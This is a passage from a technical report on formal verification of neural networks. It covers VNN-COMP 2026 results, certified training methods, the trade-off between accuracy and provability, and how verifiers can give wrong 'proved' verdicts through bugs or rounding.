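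SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, or 46 percent of all questions. It reached correct verdicts on only 16 of the benchmarks, so these totals overstate how far it trails the winner. On the same 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 violations and 1,607 proofs, so SuperSimple found 93 percent as many violations but only 34 percent as many proofs. SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers on one benchmark, and some of the difference may come from hardware, since it ran without a graphics processor. Still, splitting and tighter relaxations mostly add proofs, and a system cannot pass a deployment gate without them.

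The benchmarks in the table differ widely. A dash means that SuperSimple reached no correct verdict.

| Benchmark | Questions | α,β-CROWN: proved | violated | not decided | SuperSimple: proved | violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 54 | 38 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 | 120 | 29 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 161 | 662 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
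| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 | 33 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | – | – |
| Hard certified-training set | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | – | – |

The attack and the bounds decide all but one of the questions about the malware classifiers. They decide 92 of the 186 questions about ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, and the rest need branch and bound. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes, SuperSimple found as many violations as the winner but no proofs, largely because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that CROWN could verify.

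### Why size is a poor guide

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it. The vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN reached no verdict on 77 of 200 questions about them. One of the smallest networks, with 275 parameters, belongs to a benchmark on the stability of a controller for a simulated drone. PyRAT, which placed third in the competition, found eight violations in that benchmark but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 of the benchmark's questions.

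The number of parameters mainly determines how long one pass of bound propagation takes. The number of passes depends on how many neurons are unstable and how loose their relaxations are, both of which depend on the input region as much as on the network. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, and a small change to one pixel leaves most neurons stable. In the drone benchmark, the region is a ring of possible vehicle states, so even a tiny network can behave differently across it.

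Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University used this fact to make verification problems harder on purpose. Their program, ReluSplitter, takes a network and a property from an older benchmark and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The 2026 benchmark includes both original and rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN proved 96 of its properties, PyRAT 70 and SuperSimple 28. The rewriting is the practical counterpart of the theoretical result that two networks with identical behaviour can get different verdicts.

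The type of operation matters too. Transformers multiply computed values by one another and apply a softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Both operations are harder to enclose tightly than a ReLU. The traffic sign networks use a sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a neuron's input near zero can flip its output. The properties specified for these networks require robustness at five radii around each image. α,β-CROWN found violations for 36 of the 45 properties and proved none. Since at most nine of the properties can be true, the lack of proofs doesn't mean that the verifier failed completely.

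### How the choice of questions affects the share

Several benchmarks leave out easy questions. The CIFAR-100 benchmark and a similar one based on TinyImageNet exclude images that plain CROWN could verify and keep only a small proportion, about 18 percent, with a known counterexample. The vision transformer benchmark excludes both easily proved images and those on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. For the power-grid benchmark, the designers adjusted the radii and thresholds until a simple attack no longer succeeded. These filters are sensible for a contest, because a question that every tool answers does not help rank the tools. But a developer's own list of properties would include easy cases, so verifiers should decide a larger share of it than of a filtered benchmark.

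The hard certified-training benchmark shows how much the selection of questions can affect the share a verifier decides. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He then sorted the questions by running time and drew ten per network: two that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken up to 100, three that had taken up to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Questions that had timed out therefore make up 30 percent of the benchmark, but only 5 percent of the original 60,000. As a result, the same verifier on the same networks decides 63 percent of the questions in the contest and 95 percent of those in the full test sets.

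Other choices make the results look better than a developer should expect. Many of the networks are simplified versions of what people use. The vision transformer benchmark cuts the number of layers and attention heads and replaces one kind of normalisation with another that is easier to verify. The resulting models classify only about 60 percent of their ten-class test images correctly. The object detector in the competition has a much smaller core than the original model, YOLOv2. The database index benchmark replaces a tree of small networks with one larger network, because verifiers had trouble with the step that chooses between the small ones.

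The regions can also be very small. In a benchmark on cameras for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 questions, and a typical question lets the camera move by a hundredth of a millimetre. Some benchmarks use larger regions. In one on safety certificates for controllers, the region is the entire range of states the system can be in. α,β-CROWN decided all 12 of those questions, on networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

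Contest results also depend on tuning. The teams supply their own settings, and some, including the developers of NNV, choose a different method for each benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that in 2025 the teams had to fix their settings before the final questions became public, so they could tune a tool to a type of network but not to individual questions. NeuralSAT's developers run it without any tuning. On the 22 benchmarks it entered, it decided 81 percent of the questions, against 94 percent for α,β-CROWN. The two tools also differ in method, so tuning explains only part of that gap, and NeuralSAT also gave 94 wrong answers. A developer required to verify a network before deployment could legitimately tune a verifier to it, but most developers lack the expertise. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future contests.

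The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. This may give the team an advantage, because it knows the networks well and its tool supports every operation in them. But the team also filtered out the questions that its own basic method solves easily, and some of the tool's lowest shares of decided questions are on these benchmarks.

### Decided does not mean passed

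The competition counts finding a violation as a success for the verifier, but it means the developer would be refused deployment. Of the 3,164 questions that α,β-CROWN decided, 37 percent ended in a counterexample. The share was higher for the sentence classifiers. Each of their questions takes a sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, and requires the network to give the same answer throughout a box that contains the numerical representations of many rewordings. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 of these questions and found violations in 662. It also decided all 245 questions in a smaller extended track, for benchmarks with less support among the teams, and found violations in 154.

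α,β-CROWN proved every property in only two of the 24 regular benchmarks: the 18 properties on VGG-16 and the 194 on networks that support databases and video streaming. Benchmark designers often include false properties on purpose, so this count is not a fair estimate of how many systems would meet a verification requirement for deployment. The share of properties solved differs from the share proved, because disproving a property also counts as solving it. A network can therefore fail most of its requirements even when the verifier's result is "100 percent solved."

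It makes more sense to leave out the violations when estimating how often "unknown" would be the reason for a refusal. α,β-CROWN found no counterexample for 2,191 questions and proved the property in 1,982 of them, or 90 percent. The other 209 include true properties it could not prove and false ones it could not refute, but how many of each is not known.

The vision transformer benchmark shows another difficulty with counting proofs. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported "proved" for all 200 questions, while the next best tool managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. A program that answered "proved" every time would have received the same score as ACT. ACT may have a method that suits transformers unusually well, but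 it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so it seems safer to use the figure of 123 until someone confirms the rest.

### More time, better tools

A deployment gate could allow hours or days where the competition allows minutes, but a rough estimate from the hard certified-training set suggests that the extra time would resolve few "unknown" verdicts. In Kaulen's original runs, 42 of the set's 60 questions had finished within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN decided 38. If the hardware and settings were comparable, almost tripling the time produced about four more verdicts. This fits the way branch and bound works, since when no case closes early, doubling the time allows just one more level of splits. Longer runs do settle some problems, such as the drone stability proof that took 22 hours, but a developer can't rely on that happening.

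The 2,994 runs that timed out in Kaulen's original experiments used more than 830 hours of computing time. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) is about predicting which runs will time out and stopping them early. A run that is stopped early ends in "unknown", so a wrong prediction can't cause a false pass, but it can cause a false refusal if the verifier would have found a proof in the remaining time. A developer could use early stopping to work through a long list of properties quickly, then return to the unsettled ones with a longer time limit. Early stopping would be harder to justify as the basis for a final decision about a very valuable system.

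Tools also improve, but the competition is a poor measure of how fast, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026 and each year's scores are relative to that year's best tool. The organisers would like to add benchmarks designed to track progress. There is weak evidence of improvement in NeuralSAT's ranking. Its entry lists the same version of its code in both years, but it fell from second in 2025 to fourth in 2026, when Vibecheck and an updated PyRAT also finished ahead of it.

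The ACAS Xu networks allow a better comparison over a longer period. In 2017, Reluplex took from seconds to days per question and left five without a verdict. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 questions within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement. "Unknown" results would no longer keep this system from passing a deployment gate, but the 47 violations would, at least until someone decided which properties were too strict.

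Vibecheck suggests that strong verifiers may become much easier to produce. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the code from their instructions. It combines most of the methods in the literature, including bound propagation with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming, and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they think may be new. Vibecheck decided only 56 fewer questions than α,β-CROWN, which builds on papers going back to 2018, though it decided one more on TinyImageNet. The organisers recorded no wrong verdicts for Vibecheck. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 1,378 correct verdicts, although it was entered in about half as many benchmarks and ran without a graphics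 processor. Bak is one of the competition's organisers and proposed several of its benchmarks, so the pair knew the field unusually well.

If two people can build a verifier of this quality in two months, a regulator could plausibly commission its own, or require proofs from two verifiers with separate code. A developer could also have an AI system adapt a verifier to an unusual network. The decided share doesn't show whether anyone should trust a "proved" verdict from code that an AI wrote.

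### Verifying the program instead of the model

A stricter deployment condition could require a proof about the program that actually runs, including its rounding errors, instead of the idealised function that most of the competition's verifiers analyse. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how far existing tools for checking ordinary software can provide such proofs. They wrote 912 small C programs, called NeuroCodeBench 2.0, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program has one property to check, and the researchers established in advance whether it holds, for instance by trying every possible 32-bit input or by constructing the network around a known answer. They then ran eight software verifiers on the programs, allowing each verifier 900 seconds of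 processor time per program.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3 percent, and an inconclusive result on the remaining 86 percent.

| Software verifier | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
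| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC was the only tool to reach a verdict on more than half of the programs, and about a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC reached the most verdicts, deciding 18 percent of the programs. Manino and his co-authors all work on ESBMC, but they ran the published version unchanged. Inconclusive results had different causes. ESBMC ran out of time on 539 programs and out of memory on 211, so more time and memory might help. 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 programs and timed out on only four, so more time would make little difference. Many of the tools stop without a verdict when they reach a mathematical function they do not support. To fix this, the researchers supplied the code of those functions, which reduced the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka but added almost no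 correct ones.

The average share of correct verdicts falls from 42 percent for single layers to less than 10 percent for every group of complete networks. The study includes two groups of networks from the 2022 verification competition, with 64 to 512 neurons each. The larger group has 296 questions about controllers. CBMC reached a verdict on 80 of them and was the only tool to reach any. No tool reached a verdict on the smaller group.

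Networks that encode logic puzzles appear in both settings. Manino also proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark of such networks, which are much like those in the proof that verification is NP-hard. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and three other tools decided all 100 questions, on puzzles with up to 100 variables. ESBMC solved 16 of the 96 puzzle networks in NeuroCodeBench, none with more than eight variables. The two sets of puzzles are not identical, but the gap in results is too large for that alone to explain. It arises partly because rounding removes the linear structure that relaxations and linear programs depend on.

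Verifiers currently reach verdicts often on an idealised network but infrequently on the running code. Progress on running code has been uneven. Manino and colleagues also ran the competition versions of ESBMC from 2018 to 2026 on the same programs. The 2024 version solved 162 correctly. The 2025 version solved 231 correctly but made ten mistakes, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no mistakes.

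## Training networks so that proofs succeed

A developer who expects a deployment gate can prepare for it during training. Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss. This greatly reduces "unknown" verdicts. For image classifiers, it also lowers accuracy, and most remaining failures are wrong answers and real violations.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

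Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For an image of class y, let mⱼ be the score of class y minus the score of class j. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is

L = ln(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵧ exp(−mⱼ)),

which is close to zero when all these margins are large. A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the box around the image, so what matters is the worst case in that box. Computing the worst case exactly is as hard as verification, but developers can estimate it from either side. An attack finds a bad image in the box, and the loss at that image, L_adv, is at most the worst case. Interval propagation gives a lower bound on each margin, and the loss computed from those bounds, L_ver, is at least the worst case.

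Training on L_adv alone, known as adversarial training, produces networks that withstand attacks but are hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tried to verify seven-layer image classifiers trained this way, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and got no proof for any of the first ten test images. Smaller networks can be exceptions. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties of two vision transformers, which had 100 properties each. One of the two had only adversarial training, so at least 23 of the proofs were for that network.

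Training on L_ver alone has the opposite result: networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, simply mix the two. Their MTL-IBP loss is

L = (1 − λ)L_adv + λL_ver,

with a weight λ between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two classes, the attack finds a margin of 2, and the interval bound on the margin is −3. Then L_adv is 0.13 and L_ver is 3.05. With λ = 0.05 the mixed loss is 0.27, and more than half of it comes from the bound. Even a small λ therefore has a large effect while the bounds are loose.

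De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if a single setting can move it continuously from L_adv to L_ver. Their CC-IBP loss, which mixes the margins instead of the losses, is expressive. An older method, SABR, is too, and it computes intervals over a smaller box around the attacked image. All of these gave strong results after careful tuning, which suggests that the exact form of the mixture matters less than being able to adjust it.

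### What the bound does to the weights

A variant of the earlier toy network shows why this helps. Let y = w₁ReLU(x) − w₂ReLU(x), where x is between −1 and 1 and the weights are nonnegative. The output depends on the weights only through w₁ − w₂, so w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = 0 give the same ordinary loss and the same results under attack. But the interval bounds on y are −w₂ and w₁, which tighten as the weights shrink. A loss that includes these bounds favours the zero weights, for which the intervals are exact.

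Training on the bound also reduces the number of unstable neurons. An unstable neuron passes on an interval from 0 to its upper limit u, so training can tighten the bounds by lowering u to zero. This makes the neuron stable, but it then contributes nothing to the classification of that image.

Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons are unstable by feeding 50 noisy copies of each image through their networks and counting the neurons that switched state. On handwritten digits at radius 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as a strong form of adversarial training did.

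Training with linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals, often gives worse networks. Researchers attribute this to losses that jump or change too sharply as the weights change. Mao and colleagues found that at small radii, the networks with the most proofs had the interval bounds furthest from exact. Verifying these networks relies on branch and bound to make up the difference. The best λ therefore depends on the verifier, and a developer who tunes for both accuracy and proofs will tend to end up near the limit of what the verifier can do, which causes some of the timeouts.

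### Sixty thousand questions

Konstantin Kaulen trained six classifiers with MTL-IBP, four on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and two on TinyImageNet (somewhat larger images in 200 classes). He drew the competition's hard certified-training benchmark from 60,000 runs on these networks. Ladner and colleagues list the timeouts for each network, which together make up 4.99 percent of the runs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run.

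They also give each network's certified accuracy and its standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly. The rest of the breakdown follows if every timeout fell on a correctly classified image. This assumption is reasonable because a misclassified image is itself a counterexample, so the verifier doesn't have to search for one. In the table, "refuted" means that the network classifies the image correctly but the verifier found a counterexample nearby. All figures are percentages of the test images.

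| Images and radius | Network | Proved | Misclassified | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04 | 16.46 | 10.92 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 60.28 | 14.63 | 10.76 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49 | 42.81 | 20.36 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 34.60 | 42.26 | 21.82 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81 | 58.79 | 11.04 | 2.36 |
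| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 28.35 | 58.11 | 9.53 | 4.01 |

The first network classifies 83.54 percent of images correctly. This includes the 66.04 percent with proofs, the 6.58 percent for which verification timed out, and about 11 percent that the network classifies correctly but not robustly. A gate that required correct and robust classification of every test image would reject this network because of 1,646 errors, 1,092 violations and 658 "unknown" verdicts. A perfect verifier would eliminate only the "unknown" verdicts, so it could raise the proved share to 72.62 percent at most. Across all six networks, 67 percent of the images without a proof are misclassified, 24 percent are violations and 9 percent are "unknown".

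A more realistic gate would set a minimum certified accuracy, and timeouts could then determine whether a network passes. With a minimum of 70 percent, the first network would fail, although its true robust accuracy might be high enough. Timeouts can also affect the choice between networks. They leave the robust accuracy of the wide CNN-7 at the same radius somewhere between 60.28 and 74.61 percent. It may be the more robust of the two networks, but the narrower one would score higher under a gate that counts proofs.

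Timeouts are far rarer at radius 8/255 than at 2/255, even though a larger radius usually produces more "unknown" verdicts for an ordinary network. Each of these networks was trained for the radius at which Kaulen tested it, and Mao and colleagues found that training for a larger radius makes interval bounds much tighter. At 8/255, the verifier therefore resolves nearly every query, but the network misclassifies more than 40 percent of the images.

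### The price in accuracy

Certified accuracy counts only correct classifications, because a network can be robust on an input it misclassifies. Certified networks have much lower standard accuracy than networks of the same design trained in other ways. The next table combines results for the competition's CNN-7 networks with reference figures from Mao and colleagues for the same design. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns of figures give standard accuracy.

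| Images and radius | Normal training | Adversarial training | Certified training | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 41.21 | 27.81 |

At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified training nearly doubles the error rate, from 8.7 to 16.5 percent. About a third of the increase also appears with adversarial training, so that part comes from making the network robust more than from making it provable. At 8/255 the error rate is almost five times that of normal training. At that radius, the certified network has proofs for 35.49 percent of images, about the same as the 35.93 percent on which the adversarially trained network withstood strong attacks in tests, but its accuracy is more than 21 points lower. On easy tasks, certified training reduces accuracy very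 little. For handwritten digits at radius 0.1, an MTL-IBP network classified 99.18 percent of images correctly and had proofs for 98.37 percent, compared with an accuracy of 99.50 percent after normal training.

Some of the accuracy lost in certified training may be due to poor tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out that researchers usually publish one setting per method, although every method can be tuned to favor standard or certified accuracy to different degrees. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures. Older methods did much better than their published results. For example, CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained more than five points on both measures on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255.

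At 8/255, better tuning mostly showed how little the field has advanced. Plain interval training reached 50.98 percent standard and 35.35 percent certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 54.18 and 35.27. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that methods from a different family, which limit how fast a network's output can change with its input, lead at this radius. The same paper uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certified one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this added an average of 1.76 points of standard accuracy and 0.92 points of certified accuracy. These gains are about as large as the best recent advances but small compared with the gap to normal training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also trains with a teacher.

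Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the same images they use for the final test. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse. The individual proofs remain valid, but the certified accuracy no longer predicts how the network will do on new images. A regulator that sets a minimum certified accuracy would therefore need test images that the developer has never used.

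One recommendation is to develop networks that are quick to verify, instead of allowing verifiers ever more time. For MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the same settings still performed best.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, pursue the same aim with a different loss. They enclose the possible outputs in a zonotope, a set of points of the form

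c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1.

Interval training uses only the gradient for the worst output. Set-based training gives each possible output its own gradient, partly towards the centre c, so that the whole set shrinks. The goal is a network that a fast verifier can verify without splitting. A competition benchmark has 180 questions about networks from normal, interval and set-based training. α,β-CROWN proved 25 of its properties, and SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 21. Splitting added few proofs there, but the best tools also found 127 violations, and the totals do not show how much each kind of training helped.

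### Controllers that come with a proof

Certified training works much better for controllers of simple machines. These have few inputs, so a single property can cover the whole working range instead of a tiny box around one example. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, a second network that serves as a measure of energy. V is zero at the target state, such as a drone hovering level, and positive everywhere else. If x′ is the state that follows x one time step later, the property is:

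for every x in the box B with V(x) < ρ, V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ lies in B.

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Since x′ also lies in B and has a lower V, the property applies to it too. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the machine settles at its target. The guarantee covers every starting state in B with V below ρ.

Earlier methods trained on individual counterexamples until attacks found no more, and only then ran a verifier. The new method, CT-BaB, cuts B into small boxes at the start. For each box it computes an upper bound on how badly the property can fail, then adjusts both networks to lower that bound. After each pass, it halves the boxes whose bound still allows a failure. Another term in the loss rewards a large guaranteed region. Without it, training could satisfy the property trivially by making V so large that almost no state has a value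 below ρ.

α,β-CROWN proved the property for all nine systems that Shi and colleagues tried. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the proof took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the previous best method, and the guaranteed region was 16 times larger. In a harder version, the controller has to estimate the drone's state from sensor readings. There the time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the region grew 164-fold. That proof depended on reusing the boxes from training. When the verifier started from the uncut B, it had not finished after 12 hours. The same network and property would thus have got "unknown" at a gate with a 12-hour limit, unless the developer had kept the boxes and submitted them with the network.

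The guaranteed region in the harder drone problem, which has eight inputs, is still only about 0.1 percent of B by volume, compared with 88 percent for a pendulum with two inputs. Part of the difference is geometric, since even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 percent of it. Shi and colleagues tried no system with more than eight inputs, and they warn that verification may fail for systems with many more.

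### Whether the price is worth paying

One view is that provability is a design requirement, like a weight limit for an aircraft part. A developer who can't build a provable network for a task should then simplify the task or use something other than a neural network. The controllers support this view, because designing them for proof led to larger guarantees and faster verification, though training usually took longer. Even for image classifiers, much of the difficulty of verification comes from how people train the networks, so complexity is a weaker excuse for not verifying a network than it seems.

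The opposing view is that, for demanding perception tasks, requiring verification before deployment would force developers to deploy a less accurate network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified network makes about five more errors per 100 ordinary images than the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 72 percent of images, but its true robustness could be lower. If it were robust on only 56 percent, and each network's accuracy under attack were no higher than its robust share, the certified network would make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than a third of all images, a rate that few cameras face.

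This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. A supporter of requiring proof would object that if one successful attack could cause a disaster, a proof may justify accepting many ordinary mistakes. But a driver-assistance camera that misreads more signs in normal traffic is also dangerous, and certified training cannot yet avoid this tradeoff between provability and ordinary accuracy. For perception, the case for requiring proof is therefore strongest where ordinary errors do little harm and deliberate attacks are likely and would do serious harm.

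## When "proved" is wrong

The gate's second premise is that a "proved" verdict is true of the deployed system. This premise can fail for three reasons. The verifier may have a bug. Even if its code is correct, rounding in its arithmetic may turn a bound that just fails into one that just passes. Or the proof may be correct for the mathematical network while the program that runs computes something slightly different. Treating "unknown" verdicts strictly doesn't protect against any of these errors, because the gate does not recheck a property once it is "proved".

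### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one wrong answer, and together they gave 1,135. The organisers' count includes both false proofs, where a tool answers "proved" for a property that has a counterexample, and invalid counterexamples, where a tool answers "violated" but the input it gives does not break the property. Ladner and colleagues penalise both equally, but a false proof is worse when verification is a condition for deployment, because it lets a faulty system through. An invalid counterexample at worst holds back a good system until someone runs the input through the network and sees that the property holds for it.

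Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, accounts for 955 of the errors. Shriver reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid.

The competition's tables help sort some of the other 180 errors into false proofs and invalid counterexamples. They mark each wrong answer next to the settled verdict for that question. If other tools proved the property, or if no tool settled it, the wrong answer must have been an invalid counterexample, because "proved" would have counted as correct. If the property is violated, the error could be of either kind. The totals also limit how many errors can fall into each group. NeuralSAT made 86 errors on the sentence classifiers, where 418 properties hold and 662 fail. It correctly proved 390 of the 418, so at most 28 of its errors can concern true properties and at least 58 must concern violated ones. Its other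 eight errors all concern violated properties.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Invalid counterexample | Violated property, either kind | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 0 | at least 66 | up to 28 |
| nnenum | 58 | 0 | at least 2 | up to 56 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| ACT | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The winner's single error was therefore an invalid counterexample, which could not have caused a false pass. At least 92 of the 180 errors concern violated properties and could be false proofs. Up to 84 are unclear, and some of these could be false proofs too. The tables do not confirm any false proofs, but the organisers also publish each tool's raw result files, which should show whether there were any.

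### A stricter test for counterexamples

Some of these errors may come from a change in the rules. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance and still count. Suppose that a network's output equals its input x, the region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.00005 is accepted and gives an output above 1. One tool could prove the property while another reported a violation, and both answers could count as correct.

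In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the region. The organisers ran it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and checked the output against the property. The tool earned its points if the output met the conditions for a violation to within 0.0001, but its counterexample could overturn another tool's "proved" only if the output met them without that tolerance.

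A tool now loses 150 points if it rounds an input to a value just outside the region. Such rounding may explain SuperSimple's errors, which are all on the networks that encode logic puzzles. A genuine counterexample for these networks has only zeros and ones as inputs, so a search that ends near those values can easily miss it.

Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference run is also a rounded calculation, so a borderline case can give a different result on other software or hardware. A developer who must pass verification before deployment can take the simpler option of running the counterexample on the system that will be deployed.

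### Proofs that nobody can check

The competition accepts a "proved" result until someone refutes it, so a wrong one can stand when counterexamples are hard to find. For example, ACT reported 200 proofs on the vision transformer benchmark. The benchmark leaves out easily attacked images, so rival tools had little chance of refuting any of these proofs, and up to 77 of them have no support from any other tool.

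There are reasons to doubt ACT's transformer proofs. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which are easier to analyse than transformers, ACT found 35 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 127. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, ACT got seven of the eight violated properties wrong. If those seven errors were false proofs, it answered "proved" to 71 of the 72 questions there, much as it did on the transformers. ACT does have a built-in check that runs sample inputs through the network and compares the results with the computed bounds, which should catch some bugs. But nobody can check such a claim without a certificate. This is tolerable in a contest, but a deployment gate with the same rule would accept all 200 properties.

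A clean record is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox can answer "unsat" without a proof, yet 204 of its "unsat" answers in the competition counted as correct. On ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, it gave 115 such answers and none was wrong. A program that proves nothing can build up nearly the same record as a sound verifier, as long as most of the properties it fails to refute are true.

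### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench avoids this problem by embedding a counterexample that standard attacks have difficulty finding in some of its 60 questions. Its designers therefore know that "proved" is wrong for these questions, even if no tool can refute it. The benchmark's two networks use only common operations that most verifiers support. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, building on *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou and co-authors.

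In the competition, tools found valid counterexamples for 45 of the questions, proved the property for 14 and left one open. The counterexamples were hard to find. SuperSimple's standard attack found none of the 45, PyRAT found seven, NeuralSAT 13 and Vibecheck 39. α,β-CROWN found all 45, but it needed at least 20 seconds for each, compared with about a third of a second for a typical counterexample on ACAS Xu.

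Soundness doesn't depend on how many violations a tool finds, so a tool that answers "unknown" to all 45 questions passes the test. NeuralSAT was the only tool with errors on these questions, and it made eight. Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA, n2v, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN gave no false proof.

This is better evidence than a clean record on ordinary benchmarks, but a tool that makes no mistake in 45 tries could still have an error rate of about 6 percent on such questions. The α,β-CROWN team also knew its own benchmark and could have fixed any bugs it revealed. The benchmark provides no evidence about whether ACT's 200 proofs are correct, because ACT did not enter and the networks contain no transformer operations. In 2026 the organisers also did not use the known answers as the standard of correctness, so a false proof was penalised only if some tool found the counterexample. They plan to explore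 using the known answers. A regulator could keep a private set of planted questions and test every verifier on it before accepting its proofs.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It has no way to represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum can then depend on its order:

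(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, both lines give 1.

Verifiers can avoid this kind of error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the first line, the sum in brackets then lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the final result lies between 0 and 2, an interval that contains the exact answer, 1. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with this kind of rounding always contains the exact answer, regardless of the order of operations. The bounds become slightly wider, which leads to an occasional extra "unknown". PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but they do not make the same claim for the graphics processors they also use for large networks.

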